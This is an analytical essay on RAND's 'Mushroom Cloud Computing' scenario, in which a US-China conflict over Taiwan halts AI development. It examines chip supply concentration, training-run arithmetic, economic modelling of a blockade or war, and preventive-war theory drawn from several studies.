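# "Mushroom Cloud Computing": halted AI development and great-power competition

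## Where the scenario comes from and what a halt means

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" is one of eight hypothetical futures in a July 2025 report on artificial general intelligence and world politics by RAND, an American policy research organization. In the scenario, the United States leads in AI, China fears a permanent loss of power, and the resulting conflict halts AI development. The scenario is part of a wider debate about how governments might halt the development of more capable AI systems, or force one another to stop, through treaties, sabotage or war.

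Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms humans in every field. The boundary of AGI is imprecise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks", and the RAND team say they care more about the effects of very capable AI than about the definition.

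A halt stops the development of more capable AI, but existing systems may keep running. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are most worried about superintelligence, but they would stop development before AGI because a system that can automate AI research could shorten the time needed to reach superintelligence.

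### Eight futures on two axes

Pavel and colleagues sort their scenarios by two questions. One is how centralized development is, meaning whether a single actor or small coalition leads or many actors race closely. This depends heavily on cost. If AGI takes enormous computing power, few can afford to build it, and a breakthrough that made training cheap would spread the technology quickly. Governments can also influence centralization through export controls on chips or rules about who may do the research.

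The other question is who gains power. The authors allow four answers: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops.

| Development | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized: several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | **The Corked Bottle** (halt by treaty) |
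| Centralized: one actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | **Mushroom Cloud Computing** (halt by war) |

The two axes are not independent, as the authors acknowledge. Export controls are a geopolitical decision, and they change how many actors can compete.

The last column is the least consistent part of the scheme. Pavel and colleagues describe a halt as an outcome in which every actor judges AGI too risky to build, so it never arrives and has no effect on geopolitics. That description fits a treaty signed after a frightening accident, but it fits a war rather badly. In the war scenario, China fears its rival more than the technology, and a conflict between two nuclear powers would reshape world politics whether or not anyone built AGI. The text of the scenario does not describe the halt; the word appears in the heading, and the table adds "War" in brackets.

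Late 2026 only partly fits the centralized row. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. More recent reports differ. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a record-low performance gap of about 3 percent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, since a few points on a test can take months to make up. Either way, the American lead is shorter than in RAND's "The New '90s", where rivals trail by more than a year.

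### How RAND built the scenarios

The project grew out of *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), which sketched four futures in which AI development continued. The futures differed in who controlled AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organizations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and firms.

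For the 2025 report, the team began with published research, which they found through searches such as "geopolitics and AI". They thought the subject had too little theory, so they added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They then wrote exploratory scenarios in the style of assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners write down what a plan takes for granted and look for signs that an assumption is failing. The whole exercise assumes that AGI is possible and that it will transform the world.

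The team chose scenarios for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response from policymakers. This is a defensible way to prepare for trouble, but it means that the inclusion of a war among the eight scenarios is no evidence that such a war is likely. The team assigns no probabilities and says outright that the scenarios are not predictions.

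Next came 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviewees did not see the eight futures in the table. They saw a shorter, earlier set:

- a "New Renaissance", in which AGI advances under strict controls;
- a "Corked Bottle", in which fear of the risks leads to regulation that stops development;
- failures of governance, in which AI itself comes to dominate, one country or alliance takes control, or nonstate actors produce a "neo-medieval" disorder.

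The experts were therefore shown an early version of the treaty halt, but not the war scenario. The interviewers asked what other scenarios policymakers should consider, so somebody may have proposed it. But the published summary of the interviews does not mention an attack to stop a rival's AI programme. It covers centralization, China's position as the nearest competitor, doubts about global governance and the disruption of society. The 26 interviews support the war scenario less than their number might suggest, and it rests mainly on the authors' reading and their historical analogies.

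Pavel and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. The set of scenarios is not exhaustive, and any of its assumptions may prove false. Most interviewees were AI specialists, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical matters, and anything the experts overlooked may also be missing from the report. Such omissions matter most for a war scenario, which requires expertise in military strategy and Chinese politics.

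### Training, running and the chips that do both

Most proposals for an agreed halt would stop the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones. A modern AI model is a network of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on huge amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The finished model then runs each time somebody asks it a question, a process engineers call inference.

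The line between training and inference is blurry, which makes a treaty harder to draft. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps before answering, and they do better with more computing power, so a ban on training alone would still allow that kind of improvement. The same chips can also do both jobs, so a busy data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for monitoring devices that could distinguish training from inference, and notes that work on them has not gone beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A usable device would have to withstand tampering by a state.

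The chips come from very few places. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes the processors for the leading American designers and joins them to memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, a step known as advanced packaging. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and American regulators consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The printing machines score 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, the amount that a single firm with 90 percent of the market contributes. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. The use of AI models, the focus of most public argument about monopoly,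 scores only about 1,150.

New companies can't easily start making frontier AI chips, and they can hardly do so in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges covert factories for these chips infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex. These barriers make it easier to count chips under a treaty, but they also make it dangerous to concentrate so much of the world's capacity in Taiwan. Akimitsu argues that the threat from such a bottleneck is losing the supply itself, not paying a higher price.

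In their 2023 paper, Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the chokepoints of nuclear nonproliferation and that computing power was widely available. Akimitsu's figures are strong evidence against this for frontier training. Their earlier view is more plausible for finished models, because these are software and can be copied anywhere once somebody steals or releases the weights.

### How long a training run takes

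Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The time a run takes follows from simple division:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)**

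The last term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs and applies the same relation in reverse to estimate the size of past runs. For example, the image model iGPT-L took 2,500 chip-days on hardware with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30 percent use, that is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

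The Nvidia H100, a common yardstick for AI computing power, can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low numerical precision. At half capacity, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days, while sixteen H100s would need close to 200 years.

If an attacker destroyed nine-tenths of the large cluster, the same run would take about four months. That is a serious delay but not a halt. To stop development for good, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the computing power or prevent its replacement, which would mean targeting the chip factories. A treaty can instead cap the total FLOP used in a training run. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to grow more capable over time. The cap would therefore have to be lowered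 repeatedly to remain as restrictive.

### Attack, stability and defection

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Pavel and colleagues use both words about their war scenario without defining either, but the logic they describe is preventive. China acts because it expects to be weaker in future, and no American attack is imminent. A preventive attacker relies on a forecast, and forecasts about AI are often wrong. It also has more time than a pre-emptive attacker to try alternatives to force.

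Strategic stability is the condition in which no great power gains by striking first or by rushing to arm. It is disputed whether a race towards AGI would damage stability and whether a halt would restore it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. A halt that left each side guessing about the other's hidden work might make them less stable.

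A halt is vulnerable to defection, which means continuing or resuming restricted AI development while others hold back. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. Two captured partners in crime must each choose between silence and betrayal. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Two states that have promised to stop may face the same choice. Each would prefer a joint halt to an unrestrained race, but would most like to continue while the other stops. Whether AI competition has this structure depends on how much a state expects to gain from winning the race and how much it fears the technology.

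### Three routes to a halt

**War** halts AI development when one power attacks another, or seizes what it needs to build AI, and the fighting destroys or cuts off the chips, factories and data centres that development depends on. The name "Mushroom Cloud Computing" refers only to this route. Nobody has to verify the halt while the destruction lasts, though a survivor with enough chips and engineers could start again.

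**Sabotage.** A state damages a rival's AI projects, or threatens to, while trying to avoid open war. The means range from cyberattacks to physical damage at a data centre. Under the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, the threat alone would deter any state from a bid for dominance. Rivals would enforce this themselves, so they must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and reach it. Actual sabotage usually causes delay, which Pavel and colleagues count alongside a full halt when they describe their outcome axis.

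In a halt by **agreement**, states promise to stop AI development and accept checks on their chips and data centres. "The Corked Bottle" imagines such a treaty with patchy verification, and Scher and colleagues have drafted one with much stricter controls. An agreement has to bind more than one country, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

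One route can lead to another. A cyberattack might provoke a war, or frighten both sides into negotiating. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also provides for disrupting superintelligence projects where sanctions and other pressure fail, so a country that refused to join could still be sabotaged under it.

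## The RAND scenario: a war over Taiwan that stops AI development

Pavel and colleagues describe the war scenario in one paragraph of the RAND report, followed by about a page of assumptions and historical comparisons. They imagine Chinese leaders who see the growing American lead in AI as a military advantage and believe China is losing ground. These leaders blame the AI lead, changes in the structure of US forces, and Washington's refusal to let China buy advanced chips.

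The prospect of AGI then makes waiting look more dangerous than acting. If the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage, a gap that China might once have hoped to close would become permanent. Chinese leaders fear economic strangulation and the loss of their hold on power at home. They do what they think national survival requires, perhaps by stepping up their efforts to control Taiwan, including with threats of military action. This risks a conflict that "could spiral out of control".

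The wording grows more tentative as events get worse. Pavel and colleagues describe China's fears in the present tense, but they write that China "might" move on Taiwan, and they mention only a threat of force. The scenario includes no invasion and no American president's decision about how to respond, whereas "The New '90s" and "The AGI Coup" describe the world that results from their events.

### What China would have to believe

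Pavel and colleagues think that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive such a conflict, whatever the technology can do. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), analysts at a Washington think tank and Georgetown University, also emphasize leaders' perceptions in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, but they doubt that Beijing holds such beliefs. It is debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is near. China seems more interested in applying AI in fields such as robotics, and some of its researchers are trying routes to advanced AI that do not rely on large language models. A leader who considers AGI hype has no reason to fight over it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that faster progress in American laboratories, continued chip restrictions and heated talk in Washington could change Beijing's mind.

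The RAND team also assumes that escalation is most likely between the two frontrunners, though any powerful state that feared permanent weakness might attack. This is reasonable because the country in second place can hope to use a delay to catch up, while one far behind would gain little from it.

China's grievance in the scenario is American export controls. The broad ban on selling advanced AI chips to China dates from October 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* recounts that Washington tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The shortage of chips has hurt China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that the head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and that the AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because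 it had too few chips.

The idea of taking Taiwan's chip industry by force is older than the broad ban. In May 2022 the prominent Chinese economist Chen Wenling argued in a public speech that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions, according to Domino Theory, a news site based in Taiwan. Chen's speech was not a statement of government policy.

Many analysts used to think that Taiwan's chip industry deterred China from starting a war, because a war would cut off China's own supply. They called this the "silicon shield". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls weaken it, because a country that can't buy the best chips loses less when their production stops. That is true of AI chips but much less so of the ordinary chips in cars and household electronics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rates China's economy as 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks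 as the US economy.

Politics would probably matter more than AI in any decision to attack. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat the AI race as an added incentive. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that war could break out before either government takes AGI seriously. Such a war would do much the same damage to chip supply, but the slowdown in AI would be a side effect.

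### How well the historical cases fit

Pavel and colleagues rely mainly on Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan faced American sanctions and felt encircled, and its government preferred war to decline. The resemblance is real, because Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off sales that summer, and its shrinking reserves left it weaker with each month of delay. It struck the American fleet to protect its main operation, the conquest of oil-rich territory in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a similar attack in a war over Taiwan. China might hit nearby American bases to keep the United States out of the fight, but this might bring in both the United States and Japan.

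The RAND paper names two differences: China has nuclear weapons, and it is deeply tied into the world economy. The paper predicts that both will restrain Beijing, though perhaps not enough if China's leaders think AGI will decide the future of national power.

Both differences weaken the analogy more than that brief treatment suggests. A nuclear arsenal makes war riskier, but it also makes decline easier to bear, because a rival can't easily conquer a country that could destroy its cities. Japan had already lost its American oil when it attacked, whereas China would be giving up trade it still has. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China's economy would shrink by 11 percent in the first year of a war, assuming all trade between the United States and China stopped.

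Chip plants are also harder for an invader to use than oil fields. An invader can repair a captured oil field and pump from it, but a chip plant needs imported machines, a steady supply of foreign materials and engineers who are willing to work. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that China could win the cooperation of TSMC's staff or rebuild such a workforce. China could deny Taiwan's chips to America far more easily than it could obtain them for itself.

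The other precedents are the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. In both cases strong states acted against a much weaker one, whereas in the RAND scenario the trailing power attacks the leader. Iraq does support the point about perception, since the invaders never found the weapons stockpiles they had given as a reason for war. Only Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was made by the weaker power, and it set off an enormous mobilization of American industry rather than halting it.

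### The missing step

The mushroom cloud appears only in the title, and the scenario mentions nuclear weapons once, as a reason for China to hold back. The RAND paper does not explain how the war stops AI development, beyond assuming that control of key points in the AI supply chain is enough to stop a rival's programme. It acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong, in which case AGI would more likely spread to many countries.

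Even if the assumption is right, it explains only why the United States would stop, and a halt requires a war that stops both countries. A China that had cut off America's chips would have good reason to continue its own AI work. If that work succeeded, the result would look like "Authoritarian Advantage", the future in which China comes out ahead. If the attack failed, the United States would still lead, after a delay.

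### How much chip supply would disappear

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking differ because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of world capacity at 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips, the processors used in phones and PCs as well as data centres. For AI chips, the figures are higher: Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, mainly in Taiwan, and the German broadcaster DW puts the company's share at over 90 percent. These higher figures are the relevant ones for AI, but they measure TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's, and some of TSMC's production is now in Arizona.

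The industry has little slack. The newsletter Stratechery reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, admitted in January 2026 that a lack of chips, not electricity, was holding back AI data centres. With buyers waiting for every chip, a large unsold reserve is unlikely.

Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China, each lasting a year. It assumed that industries that use chips would cut output in line with the fall in chip supply.

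| First-year effect | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% (outside China) |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −30% | −65% (outside China) |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Taiwanese GDP | −12.5% | −40% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would do more damage than a blockade, partly because it assumes that in a war China would also stop exporting its own chips. China has about a third of world capacity for older types. Its factories would keep those chips but still face a 30 percent shortfall. These estimates cover electronics in general, and new AI chips would be scarcer still because so few are made outside Taiwan.

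The two cases also differ in how long the loss would last. Under a blockade, chip inventories would run out within weeks, but the plants might survive and could restart once ships moved again, though they might need months to resume exports after standing idle. In an invasion, missiles could hit the plants, cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Bloomberg Economics considers both events unlikely for now and doubts that a blockade would last a full year, since one side would break it or the other would lift it.

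RAND ran a tabletop exercise on such a cutoff with American officials and companies that depend on chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that there are generally no good short-term responses, and that the countries best able to withstand the disruption have the advantage.

### How soon others could replace Taiwan

The main substitute is TSMC's own site in Arizona. Its first plant has mass-produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and the second should start making more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, and the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reports 12 planned plants for advanced chips and packaging.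 TSMC is also moving more advanced work to Japan, Semafor reported.

These plans will take years to matter. Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), predicted that the United States would have less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced processes by 2029. Lien spoke before the July announcement, so the share may be higher, but new plants take too long to build for the latest money to change it much by 2029. Packaging, the last step in making a chip, is another weakness. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that even chips made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and they thought real American independence unlikely before 2030.

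*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of how long the world would need to recover. In one report, other firms catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In a discussion, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks optimistic if the war also disrupts Taiwan's neighbours. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Bloomberg Economics expects the country to lose 23 percent of its GDP in the first year. Recovery would take 15 years only if the war did lasting damage well beyond Taiwan, because otherwise the Dutch chipmaking machines, the American chip designs and the plants in Arizona would survive.

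The new plants give China a reason to attack Taiwan early, if it intends to attack at all. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that an attack does less to slow American AI as production moves abroad. Building the plants would therefore make the United States safer in the 2030s but increase the danger before then, though only if Chinese leaders consider the effect on American AI when deciding whether to attack.

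### The chips already installed

A cutoff would stop new chips from arriving, but existing chips would keep working. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Much of the rest belonged to cloud and internet companies, and a government that cared enough about AGI could redirect part of it.

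Epoch AI puts OpenAI's own holdings at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with research and the serving of users taking roughly half each during that year. Suppose that OpenAI devoted only the research half, 850,000, to a single training run. At 50 percent use, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take:

**10²⁸ ÷ (850,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 12 million seconds, or about four and a half months**

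That is a hundred times Grok-3's milestone of 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice the run would take longer, because the chips are in several places and would lose time exchanging data. Still, one company could train a far larger model than Grok-3 with the chips it already has.

The installed chips would also remain useful for some time. In Epoch AI's data, the median leading AI chip dropped out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release. Chips drop out mostly because better ones replace them. Without better chips, engineers would keep using the old ones until they broke.

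Losing Taiwan's chips would slow the growth of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace it would grow almost fivefold in 20 months, so a complete stop in supply for that long would leave AI companies with about a fifth of the computing power they could otherwise have expected. That would be a severe setback for an industry that depends on ever larger amounts of compute, but it would not stop research on better algorithms. Collins and Erickson (2024) warn that a forced annexation of Taiwan could temporarily halt technological progress and slow economic growth for years afterwards. For AI, losing Taiwan alone is more likely to cause a sharp slowdown than a halt.

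### Which country would lose more

China's economy would suffer more than America's. In the blockade model, China's GDP loss is 2.8 times the American loss, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of China's exposure. In a war, the ratio falls to 1.7.

The United States would lose more new AI chips than China because it buys far more of them. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. But the United States would keep its existing chips, while China would lose much of its access to foreign compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A good part of this was in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and an American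 government at war would surely cut off their access. Smuggling would also become harder, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

China would then depend on domestic chips, mainly Huawei's, which come from a separate supply chain that the loss of Taiwan would not directly break. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

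A rough calculation suggests that the attack would give China time to catch up, but probably not enough to draw level with the United States. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents grow 2.6-fold in 2026, companies will add about 32 million. If Nvidia supplies two-thirds of these, Huawei's output will be at most about 850,000. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share, the United States was more than 12 million ahead of China at the end of 2025. With American supply frozen and Huawei's output constant, China would need over 14 years to close even that gap. Huawei would no doubt expand, but American supply would not stay frozen for that long.

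### What would turn a slowdown into a halt

Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons, but warns that a real war could break both limits. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* sketches one way it might. China disables the American chip plants, perhaps by cyberattack, the United States retaliates against the Chinese ones, and hardly anyone is left making advanced chips. Even then, the larger American stock of existing chips would keep running. Halting AI development would require attacks on data centres or their power supply in both countries, on a scale that prevented repair. A nuclear war could do that, and a long conventional war might, but the RAND scenario includes neither.

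A lack of money could also halt AI development. Bloomberg Economics notes that American stock markets and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, so the loss of Taiwan's chip plants could cause a crash and a slump in spending. Companies that could no longer borrow might stop training new models even while their chips still worked.

War could have the opposite effect on governments. The same essay predicts that if leaders came to take AGI seriously during a conflict, the result would be secret state projects with little room for safety research or coordination between the two sides. A government that believed AGI could win the war would have a strong reason to take over the remaining chips and keep training.

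## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI? The preventive-war studies

RAND's war scenario depends on Chinese leaders who would rather risk a war than fall permanently behind. Political scientists have a standard explanation, called a commitment problem, for why a state might start a war that leaves both sides worse off. A rising state may offer its rival a generous settlement today, but nothing will force it to keep its word once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

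*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the classic demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side has complete information about the other. Better intelligence would not remove the danger, because the declining state fears what its rival could do later, whatever the rival intends now.

### War now or a worse bargain later

Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100 points, such as influence over a region. One of them is about to build AGI. If the other fights today, it has an even chance of winning everything, and the war does 10 points of damage to each side. War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points to either state.

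If the declining state waits and its rival gets AGI, its chance of winning a war falls to 20 percent. A war would then be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points to it, so the rival can offer it 10 points and keep the other 90, which makes fighting now look better than waiting.

A deal that gave the declining state 45 points for good and the rival 55 would leave them 5 and 15 points better off, respectively, than fighting. But a rival with AGI could later break the deal and cut the 45 points to 10, and the declining state would have to accept.

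So far the declining state is certain that AGI is coming. Suppose instead that it puts the chance at *p*, and expects to keep its 50 points if AGI never arrives. Waiting is then worth 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is less than 40 only if *p* is above 25 percent. A more destructive war changes the answer a great deal:

| Value to the declining state | War costs each side 10 | War costs each side 45 |
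|---|---|---|
| Fighting now | 40 | 5 |
| Waiting, if the rival gets AGI | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting, if it does not | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of AGI above which attacking pays | 25% | 90% |

The declining state never attacks if the war would do it more than 50 points of harm, however sure it is of decline. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people who accept the same theory can disagree about AI. Some think leaders will become convinced that AGI will transform the balance of power, while others think nuclear weapons have already made war too destructive to be worth starting. The example also makes attacking look more attractive than it may be, because it assumes that a war would permanently end the threat. An attack that only delayed the rival's AI by a year would leave the attacker with the same problem and a much angrier opponent.

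Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Public commitments are weak evidence, because the gains from dominance might be so large that an aggressive government would make the same promises and break them later. Intentions can also change when new people take office or when power changes the people who hold it.

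Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival doubts that AI can bring decisive dominance, or that the United States would abuse that dominance. Washington would then only need to ease the rival's fear somewhat. In the example's less damaging war, a declining state would attack if it put the chance of a ruinous shift at 30 percent, but not if it put the chance at 20 percent.

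### The RAND study of preventive attack

The most direct study of the question comes from two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave the technical forecasts to others. They ask what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued, and whether it would tempt states to fight. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework:

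- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how effective the various ways of preventing it would be;
- how much those would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The worked example leaves out the last of these, which may matter a lot. A state that expects to fight its rival anyway gives up little by fighting early. Chinese and American leaders who were certain of a war over Taiwan would therefore find a preventive attack easier to justify than leaders who thought they could avoid that war.

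Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. That is a lot to believe, though a leader who accepts one of these claims may well accept the rest. A retitled version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

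### Would the leader attack, or the country behind?

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. In the first case, a country with AGI attacks a rival that is about to get it; in the second, a country without AGI attacks the frontrunner.

In "Mushroom Cloud Computing," China acts while it is behind and before anyone has AGI, which another RAND study ranks as less likely than the alternative. That ranking does not contradict the scenario, because RAND's scenario team chose its futures for their consequences.

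There are good reasons to think a country with AGI is more likely to attack than a country without it. Only the leader knows what the technology can do, so a rival would have to risk war based on a forecast. The leader may also believe that AGI would help it win with few losses. The rival can try to copy or steal what the leader has built instead of attacking. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support. In 1981 Israel, which was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from getting them.

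The best counterexample from the same history is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although some Americans urged it to. A leading country also has less to lose. If its rival catches up, the two are roughly equal again, whereas the country behind may fear for its survival.

The likelihood of an attack depends heavily on how long a monopoly would last. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for any of them to reshape the international order before the others catch up. If they are right, a leader would have little time to recognize its monopoly and plan a war to keep it, and the country behind would have less reason to panic. Burdette and Demelash's ranking of the two kinds of attack seems right if one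 country has had AGI for a year or more. If the gap is only months, both kinds look improbable, and it hardly matters which is likelier.

By contrast, Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence could trigger a war between the United States and its adversaries, particularly China. They note that the case for racing assumes superintelligence could overpower a great power's military. A rival that believed this would have a strong motive to attack, so anyone who argues for racing on those grounds should also expect a higher risk of war.

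Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a middle position. They write that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not stop a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

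### Fearon: nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the shift in power itself, arguing that AGI is unlikely to enable any state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, the invader would need either a first strike that destroyed the other side's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence.

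Fearon thinks neither is realistic, however clever the AI. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. For example, if a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even if each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the plan still has an almost 10 percent chance of failing, and failure could mean losing cities. Real plans have backups, which improve the odds, but the defender can add decoys and move its weapons.

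Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. His example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

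If Fearon is right, AGI would not push the declining state in the worked example from 50 points down to 10, so that state could safely wait. He concludes that the military benefits of getting AGI first are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or attacks on a rival. On this view, the Chinese leaders in RAND's scenario would be making a terrible mistake.

They might still make it, because the argument covers only some of their fears. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, and Fearon thinks they also help a state resist coercion over its most vital interests. They help much less against slow economic decline or unrest at home, which the leaders in the scenario fear as much as American military power. Fearon also does not rule out war over Taiwan. He lists it among the disputes in which states may care enough to keep raising the nuclear risk, and he allows that AI-enhanced targeting could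 help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island.

### Mueller: what leaders believe

Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote the next chapter in the collection, agrees with RAND's scenario team that leaders' beliefs about AGI could drive a conflict. Even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack. But for the AI race to cause a war, frightened leaders would also have to decide that force was a good answer, despite everything that deters them from using it. Mueller thinks deterrence usually works, and that great-power wars are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so plain.

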